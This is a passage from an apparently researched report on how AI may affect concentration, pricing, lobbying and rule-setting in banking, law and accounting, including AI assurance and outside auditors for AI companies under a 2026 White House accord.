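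AI is unlikely to have caused these increases, since most of the period came before generative AI. The finding is still relevant because AI may give more partners a reason to sell. The International Federation of Accountants counted about 200 direct private equity investments by mid-2026, which led to nearly 1,200 further deals. Its *Competition and Consolidation* warns that fees could rise, and that investor-backed firms may drop their largest and riskiest audits, leaving those clients with even less choice. It also expects better-resourced firms to compete harder for other audits. So far, the evidence on benefit plans supports the prediction of higher fees more than the prediction of stronger competition.

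### Hiring and pay

Private equity investment also changed the market for staff. Employment at firms that received it grew by roughly 40% within two years, and those firms became much more likely to buy others. Within five years, affected metropolitan areas were 8–12 percentage points more likely to be in the tenth of areas where jobs for tax and financial analysis staff were most concentrated among a few employers. This roughly doubled the chance for an average area, which is 10% by definition.

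Barrios argues that this kind of concentration can harm professionals more than higher fees harm clients. In the hiring version of the Cournot model, large employers hold wages down by recruiting fewer people. An extra worker then adds more to revenue than they are paid, and the gap, as a share of the wage, is on average the HHI of employment divided by the elasticity of labour supply. With an HHI of 0.2 and an elasticity of 2, the gap is 10%, so an extra accountant paid $80,000 adds $88,000 to revenue.

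Barrios reports that employers became more concentrated but does not report that pay fell. Accountants can move to another city or to a company's finance department, which limits how far a local employer can hold down pay. AI could also help them if rented tools make it cheaper to start a practice. But it could reduce demand for junior staff, which would lower their pay even in a market with many employers.

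Partners are in a different position because they own the firm. If AI lets a leading law firm handle more work without more associates, most of the gain goes to its partners unless clients get lower fees. A partner with loyal clients can also demand a share of any gain by threatening to take those clients to another firm. The pay gap between partners at different firms was already very wide before AI could have had much effect.

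### Prices set with AI

AI could also raise fees without changing market shares, by helping a firm work out what each client is willing to pay. Suppose each review costs a law firm $500, and one client would pay up to $1,000 while another would pay up to $800. If the firm must charge both the same, its most profitable fee is $800, and it makes a $600 profit. If it knows what each will pay, it can charge $1,000 and $800 and make an $800 profit, with the first client paying $200 more for the same work.

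To find firms building AI pricing systems, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched US online job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024 for posts that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". They then matched the employers to the accounts of listed companies. These AI posts rose from 0.12% of all pricing posts in 2010 to 1.34% in 2024, after a peak of 1.61% in 2021. Larger firms were more likely to advertise them. A firm with 10% more sales in 2010 was about one percentage point more likely to adopt AI pricing, even after controlling for productivity and research spending.

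Adams and colleagues then compared how companies grew between 2010 and 2023. The table groups firms by their number of employees in 2010 and shows the extra growth associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the AI share of a firm's pricing posts.

| Firm size | Sales | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.4% (not significant) | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Medium | +1.7% | +1.2% |
| Large | +3.2% | −0.2% (not significant) |

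The largest firms gained the most sales, but only mid-sized firms had higher markups. The largest firms therefore seem to have grown more through better pricing or lower costs than through market power. Adams and colleagues caution that the relationship between size and markups depends on how economists measure markups. The results are also correlations, and a well-run company may both adopt AI pricing early and grow for other reasons. Still, they suggest that the industry-wide link between AI and higher markups may not hold for the largest firms.

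Deloitte posted more AI pricing jobs than any other employer, and JPMorgan Chase ranked seventh, according to the Kansas City Fed. But Deloitte may have wanted many of these people to advise clients on their prices, and as a private partnership it is missing from the accounts that Adams and colleagues used. Their average results were similar when they left out financial or professional services companies, so those industries don't drive the pattern, and it is weak evidence about what banks or accounting firms charge. The data also leave out small firms that buy pricing software from a vendor.

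### Why larger firms might lobby more

A firm can also protect its position by lobbying for rules that suit it. Suppose a rule is worth $10 million a year to a profession, shared in proportion to sales, and lobbying for it costs $1 million. A firm with 30% of the market gains $3 million, so it would pay the whole cost itself. If 1,000 firms each have 0.1%, the rule is worth $10,000 to each. They could fund the campaign with $1,000 each, but every firm does better if the others pay and it does not. Small firms therefore depend on an association to lobby for them.

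But the professions have long had such associations. Lawyers in many US states must join the bar to practise, and community banks pay dues partly for training and advice, so much of the cost of organising is already covered. Small firms are also spread across nearly every congressional district, and a local banker may know the representative personally. Most US states still ban non-lawyers from owning law firms, although large investors would profit if the ban ended. This is consistent with a fragmented profession being able to defend its rules, but judges and lawyers have other reasons for keeping the ban.

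A trade association may not represent its smallest members well. *Lobbying Externalities and Competition* (Neretina, 2019) found that companies that do not lobby lose a combined $1.9 billion in market value when Congress passes a bill. Neretina argues that trade associations could speak for these companies, but that other companies have captured them.

The broadest test, McCarty and Shahshahani's *Testing Political Antitrust* (2023), used nearly a million US federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found little sign that concentrated industries have concentrated lobbying. Across sectors, there was no significant positive correlation between the leading firms' share of sales and the leading lobbyists' share of spending, and in some versions of the test the correlation was negative. Only about 39% of the top 100 firms by revenue were also among the top 100 by lobbying. Larger firms spent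 more on lobbying in total, but a smaller share of their revenue.

### How mergers affect lobbying

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) studied the narrower question of whether the same firms lobby more after they merge. Their theory starts from the Cournot model. A favourable rule, such as a barrier to new competitors, raises demand for the established firms. Competing firms pass some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. After a merger they keep more of it, so they gain more from lobbying. In the simplest case, where two firms become one, a small increase in protection adds one-eighth more to the industry's profit after the merger than before.

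Cowgill and colleagues tested this on listed US companies from 1999 to 2017. For each group of companies that eventually merged, they added up the lobbying of all its members before and after each deal, controlling for the group's total revenue. Companies choose when to merge, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they also predicted each group's mergers from waves of deals in its industries.

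| Effect of an average merger | Before-and-after comparison | Prediction from merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per year | about +$140,000 | about +$300,000 |
| Chance of starting an in-house lobbying team | +1.5 percentage points | about +7 percentage points |

The increase in lobbying spending after a merger was about 15–35% of what merging firms had typically spent. It was larger when the companies were big or worked in the same industry. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that firms had raised their spending beforehand to get the merger approved.

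These results can fit with those of McCarty and Shahshahani. If doubling a firm's revenue raises its lobbying by about 40%, two equal firms that each spent $1 million would spend $1.4 million after merging, less than their previous total of $2 million. Cowgill and colleagues found that the merged firm spends more than the two did separately, so size alone cannot explain the increase. Less competition between the two is a reasonable explanation, although the study cannot rule out every alternative.

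Their results also qualify the argument that large firms need not rely on associations. In the before-and-after comparison, each merger in an industry was linked to $154,000–$209,000 more in lobbying spending by that industry's trade associations every half-year. Large firms seem to lobby both on their own and through associations.

The study applies most directly to mergers between listed banks, since law firms and the Big Four are not listed. The theory also predicts a weaker effect in fragmented industries such as law. Lobbying could even fall if a merger joined two firms that had been lobbying against each other.

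### What lobbying earns

Lobbying matters more for market shares if it helps firms grow. Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms’ Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, found that about 12% of listed US companies lobby in a given year, but only about 5% of those in finance and insurance do. The companies that lobby are much larger than the rest, but that may be because large companies have more money to spend on it.

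To separate cause from effect, Huneeus and Kim used changes in the membership of congressional committees. When a politician joins a committee that handles the business of a company near their district, the company's connection to them becomes more useful, and the company presumably has no say in the appointment. They estimated that 10% more spending on lobbying raised revenue by 3%.

The direction of that estimated effect is more credible than its size, which seems too large. The median listed financial company that lobbied spent $50,000 a year. If such a company had $1 billion in revenue, the estimate implies that spending another $5,000 would bring in $30 million. If returns were that high, far more than one company in twenty would surely lobby.

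Estimates of lobbying's effect on productivity have also changed a good deal. In the 2018 draft, Huneeus and Kim calculated that lobbying lowered US productivity by 22%, because it helped politically active firms grow at the expense of better ones. In a later version, they estimated that ending lobbying would raise productivity by 6%. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, shows that lobbying can raise productivity if the most productive firms face the heaviest taxes or restrictions and lobby to reduce them. A large bank might help its customers by lobbying against a badly designed AI rule, but it would hurt them by lobbying for a rule that only large banks can afford to follow.

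### What the professions have lobbied for on AI

In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, reported working on AI, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that companies in software and related services accounted for 30% of these lobbyists. Finance was one of many other industries involved. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. AI suppliers appear to have much more political weight on AI than the professional firms that buy from them.

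Banks and accountants mention AI in their lobbying disclosures, but usually in a long list of subjects. Lobbyists have to name the subjects they raise, but they don't have to disclose their position or how much they spend on each one.

Large banks appear to have other lobbying priorities. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, spent $630,000 on in-house lobbyists in the last quarter of 2025. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, describes the Forum's agenda as capital requirements and digital assets. JPMorgan Chase disclosed $1.21 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, on subjects that included bank regulation, mortgages, credit cards and privacy, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026). At that rate, the bank would spend less than $5 million a year on all lobbying, compared with about $2 billion on AI.

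Community banks' lobbyists raise AI too. The *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* on congress.wiki lists AI and the administration's AI Action Plan alongside bills on forming new banks, failing banks and small-business lending. In 2026 another bank lobbying report listed the AI provisions of three House bills, on supervisors' use of technology, access to financial data and bank fraud. These subjects affect banks of every size, so the filings do not show large and small banks on opposite sides.

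KPMG's federal lobbying filings total about $2.1 million up to January 2026, and Deloitte's about $1.9 million. congress.wiki's *KPMG LLP* lists the firm's main lobbying subjects as auditing standards, tax and bills to classify accounting as a science and technology subject. The main subjects in congress.wiki's *Deloitte LLP* include accounting rules, defence technology and government purchasing. Other filings on accounting matters mention AI regulation and "accountability and attest". An attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on someone else's claims. Accounting firms would gain a new line of work if Congress required independent checks of AI systems, but a list of subjects does not prove that the firms asked for this.

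Federal lobbying filings are a poor guide to lawyers' own interests, because state courts and bar associations make most of the rules for legal practice. Many law firms appear in the filings as paid lobbyists for other companies, so they can profit from the growth in AI lobbying whatever its effect on their own profession.

The professions now lobby on AI, but lobbying filings are not evidence that AI has increased the largest firms' influence. AI could increase it indirectly by leading to more mergers. Based on estimates by Cowgill and colleagues, ten extra mergers between listed banks would add $1.4 million to $3 million a year to lobbying spending, at most about 2% of what lobbyists earned from AI work in 2025.

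The largest banks can also organise without going through Congress. InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, was personally inviting the heads of major banks and technology companies to join a coalition on AI risks. Shared safeguards could help small banks that cannot develop their own, but they could also become the standard that regulators and clients expect. Community banks would then have to meet requirements that their largest competitors wrote.

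## Who sets the rules for using AI in banking, law and accounting

Regulators, professional bodies, industry groups, clients and AI suppliers, rather than legislatures, set most of the rules on how banks, law firms and accounting firms may use AI. Large firms can spare staff for the committees that draft these rules, and some also sell advice on how to comply. Their influence could raise concentration if the rules add fixed costs, which are a greater burden for small firms.

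### How a practice becomes a rule

| Route | Who decides | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' guidance | Regulators | Criticism from examiners |
| Ethics opinions | Committees of a professional body | Discipline, if the state authority agrees with the opinion |
| Industry frameworks | Working groups of firms, trade associations and advisers | Awkward questions from regulators, insurers and clients |
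| Contract terms | Clients | Loss of the client, or a claim for breach |
| Default settings | AI suppliers | Extra work to change the settings, if the supplier allows it |

One way of setting rules often leads to another. For example, a few large banks might keep a list of every AI tool their staff use. Their compliance officers join a working group, which recommends such a list to the whole industry. An examiner then asks a community bank for its list, and a client asks its law firm for one. No law requires the list, but a firm without one now has to explain why. According to the law firm Lowenstein, state banking regulators look to industry guidance to learn what best practice is.

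Suppliers' default settings are the rules that get the least attention. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have not trained on business customers' data by default, but have trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out. A sole practitioner on a consumer plan could therefore expose a client's secrets by not changing one setting. A large firm negotiates its own contract with the supplier and has staff to read it.

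### Banks: model-risk guidance and an industry framework

Bank supervisors use "model" to mean a method that turns data into an estimate, such as a credit score. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to test their models before use, have people who did not build them challenge them, and keep checking them afterwards. The guidance was not a law, but examiners judged banks by it. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with what the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls a "risk-based approach". They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

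Community bankers' trade groups have long asked for rules scaled to a bank's size, and the new model risk guidance gives them much of what they wanted. The FDIC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, it set the threshold at $1 billion. The regulators also accepted that practices that work for large, complex banks may not suit smaller ones, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs.

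According to American Banker, the agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance because the technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", so bankers have to work out their own controls. The consultancy Protiviti reports that regulators have promised to ask for information on AI models, which would give small banks a chance to comment. For now, community bankers who wanted regulators to set standards for vendors have gained little for generative AI products.

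Industry had a direct hand in another document, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury released on 19 February 2026. Those who took part included:

- the Treasury and a committee of financial regulators, which includes the FDIC and the Federal Reserve;
- the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the Treasury on security;
- the Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, whom the first two credited as a co-author (American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*);
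- more than 100 financial institutions, trade associations, expert advisers and companies that sell tools;
- KPMG, which says that its staff contributed.

The number of participants does not show how many were community banks. Even if all 100 had been banks, they would have been about one in 40 of the country's commercial banks. Trade associations can speak for the rest, though not always for their smallest members. The U.S. Treasury says it designed its AI resources to help "particularly small and mid-sized institutions", and it wants the resources to speed up the use of AI in finance. That aim suits small banks, but the framework has 230 control objectives, each describing something a bank should be able to show it does.

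### Lawyers: the American Bar Association's opinion

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The association's president appoints the ten members, and the committee's chair at the time was Bruce Green, a law professor at Fordham University. The opinion lists the members by name and city but not employer, so it does not show which firms had a lawyer on the committee. The committee also does not normally publish drafts for comment, so there is no public record of what small firms asked for.

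The opinion created no new rules. It explained how the existing Model Rules apply to generative AI, and state authorities decide whether to follow it. Under the opinion, lawyers must:

- understand a tool well enough to use it competently, and check its output as carefully as the task requires;
- obtain a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, which a standard clause in the engagement letter does not achieve;
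- set clear policies for their staff, if they manage a firm;
- charge only for the time they actually spend, if they bill by the hour.

Some of these duties take about the same time per lawyer at any firm. A lawyer generally cannot bill a client for learning to use an ordinary AI tool, so 20 hours of learning at $400 an hour costs $8,000 in lost billing, whether the lawyer works alone or at Kirkland. Other duties take about the same total time at any firm. If reading a supplier's terms and writing a policy takes 30 hours, a sole practitioner loses most of a working week, while a firm of 4,000 lawyers spends an average of 27 seconds per lawyer. A large firm would check its suppliers more thoroughly, but even 100 times the work would take only 45 minutes per lawyer.

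State rules, by contrast, are a greater burden for national firms, which have to follow many states' positions, while a two-lawyer practice in Tampa needs to know only one. California's and Florida's bars issued their own advice before the national committee did, and more states followed.

Clients' terms may matter more to law firms than any ethics opinion. A company that forbids its outside lawyers to use AI without permission, or demands a record of each use, can enforce those terms by moving its work to another firm. A small firm with ten corporate clients could face ten different sets of terms and have little power to change any of them.

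### Auditors: the UK regulator's guidance

The Financial Reporting Council published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. It works through an example of an AI tool that helps an auditor pick out unusual ledger entries, and explains what auditors should record about the tools they use. It adds no new requirements.

Alongside the guidance, the regulator reviewed how six firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) approve new tools for their auditors. All six had approval procedures, but they generally did not measure whether the tools improved audits. The regulator therefore knows most about AI at firms with a central team to test software. A ten-partner firm that rents an audit tool has no such team, so it relies on what the vendor tells it.

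Smaller firms and their clients had more of a say in a separate study of audits for small and medium-sized companies. The FRC heard from more than 500 stakeholders on themes including regulatory burdens, complexity and the effect of investment in technology. In response, it consulted on guidance for simpler audits of these companies. It also set up an Innovation and Improvement Hub, which will look at how smaller audit firms use technology, among other things. The hub may help those firms more than the AI guidance does, since their difficulty is choosing and testing a tool rather than documenting it.

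### Selling advice on the rules

Large firms also earn money from the rules they help to write. KPMG contributed to the Treasury's framework and now publishes advice on it. A complicated framework creates more work for advisers than a simple one, so a contributor that sells advice has a reason to favour detail. But KPMG was one of more than 100 contributors and is unlikely to have shaped the result alone. People who helped to draft a control are also well placed to explain it. Smaller firms can compete for this work too. Schneider Downs, a regional firm, publishes advice on the model-risk guidance, as its larger rivals do.

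The conflict is sharper in assurance, in which an independent professional checks a company's claims against agreed criteria and gives an opinion. A firm that designs a client's AI controls and then assesses them is reviewing its own work. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, gives this example in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) and adds that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements for providers, but the same conflict arose in accounting. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company. After both collapsed, Congress tightened auditors' independence rules.

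Governments buy assurance too, and hiring a large firm does not guarantee good work. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm refunded a government department part of a fee of about A$440,000 for an assurance review of the computer system behind welfare penalties. The review cited research that did not exist, and a corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model.

The professional bodies are building their own products. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to offer two checks together. An accounting firm examines a company's security and other controls for a report known as SOC 2, and technical testers examine the company's AI agents and retest them every quarter. Any licensed accounting firm with the right skills can do SOC 2 work, so smaller firms can enter this market more easily than the market for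 auditing multinationals.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

AI companies may become the most prominent buyers of assurance. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

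This arrangement resembles the one that protects investors in listed companies, where managers run internal controls, an outside accounting firm tests them and a committee of independent directors oversees both. The similarity could help the accounting networks win the work. Some already know the companies well, since EY has long audited Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, and PwC has long audited Nvidia.

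In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

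None of the six companies appears to have named an accounting network as its auditor under the accord by 6 December. The choice may depend on what the auditor has to do. Under the accord, the auditor's task is to assess controls, which accountants do every day. But the White House's December statement describes an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would require people who can attack a model and recognise dangerous behaviour, and few accountants can. Desai argues that credible assessments need both kinds of expertise and that neither is enough on its own to assess a whole AI system, so a network might have to hire technical evaluators or work with a specialist.

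The accord does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Anthropic's existing arrangement with the consultancy Accenture shows why these gaps matter. On 18 September, before the accord, Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will attack its models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the work, although it would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).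 Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Accenture is not an accounting network, and it is unclear from the accord whether Accenture's work would fulfil Anthropic's promise to hire an external auditor. Accenture also has reason not to upset Anthropic, an important supplier. Several accounting networks would be in a similar position, including Deloitte and PwC, which are partners of Anthropic. US securities rules restrict business partnerships between a listed company and the firm that audits its accounts, but the accord has no equivalent. If the government added one, it could exclude some of the largest candidates and leave more room for specialists such as Schellman.

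The sums could be large enough to affect the accounting profession. If each of the six companies spent $200 million a year on outside evaluation, the total would be $1.2 billion, about 6% of what US listed companies pay for audits. A network that won half of that work would earn $600 million a year from a service that hardly existed in 2025. The first firms to do the work would probably also help write the standards for it. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), EY's guide for company directors, shows one network already trying to shape how boards respond.

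### Compliance departments and small firms

The main worry is that rule writers assume firms have a compliance department. If a bank needed four hours a year to document each of the Treasury's 230 control objectives, it would spend about $55,000 a year at $60 an hour.

| | Yearly cost | Total expenses | Cost as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community bank | $55,000 | $25 million | 0.22% |
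| JPMorgan, at 100 times the cost | $5.5 million | $105 billion | 0.005% |

As a share of expenses, the community bank's burden is about 40 times heavier. At 0.22%, it is still unlikely to drive a bank to sell itself, but it could be enough to stop a small AI project. In the earlier example of a bank that uses AI for its loan reviews, the bank saved about $100,000 a year after paying for the tool, and this paperwork would use up more than half of that.

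Large firms can argue that they know how these systems fail because they have run them on a large scale, and that rules drafted without them might be unworkable. They also have more to lose in absolute terms. American Banker cites figures from Gallagher Re and MIT showing that US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a very low base, since most people had not heard of generative AI in 2021. Standard insurance policies also leave gaps in cover.

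The argument from expertise is stronger than the argument from liability, because a claim that reduces a large firm's profit can put a small one out of business. But large banks know how to govern hundreds of systems that they built themselves, while a community bank mostly needs to know whether to trust a vendor's product. A working group dominated by large banks has little reason to answer that question.

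### Lighter rules for smaller firms

Regulators can reduce the burden by setting a size threshold, such as the $30 billion in the model-risk guidance, or by asking less of firms that meet certain conditions. Taking the second approach, the UK audit regulator will invite smaller firms that audit public interest entities to commit to investing in their quality management systems, the procedures a firm uses to keep its audits up to standard. Firms that accept may get lighter inspection, supervision and registration requirements during 2026 and 2027.

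These firms need the relief because they audit few public interest entities. In 2024, 40 firms audited such entities in the UK, but only 16 of them had more than ten of these audits. Suppose a small firm with five of these audits spends £200,000 a year on its quality system, and PwC, with about 290, spends ten times as much. The system would cost the small firm £40,000 per audit and PwC about £7,000. The average fee for such an audit is roughly £225,000 at firms outside the Big Four and £1.4 million at PwC, so the system would cost the small firm about 18% of its average fee and PwC about 0.5%.

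Lighter inspection also gives a firm fewer chances to prove that its audits are good. The regulator still finds a gap in quality between the largest audit firms and the others, and a cautious audit committee may hold that against a small firm even if the firm has little paperwork to do.

Desai warns that small AI developers will go without assurance if it costs too much, and suggests matching requirements to the risk. Her own firm would sell the assurance, but the warning also matters for professional firms. A community bank or small law firm often buys from a small software company, and a large client may refuse to let a product that nobody has checked handle its data.

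Other organizations don't have to follow a size threshold in a regulator's guidance. A bank with $2 billion in assets may no longer have to satisfy an examiner about its models, but its insurer, its corporate customers and a larger bank that wants to buy it can still ask for the documents an examiner would have requested.
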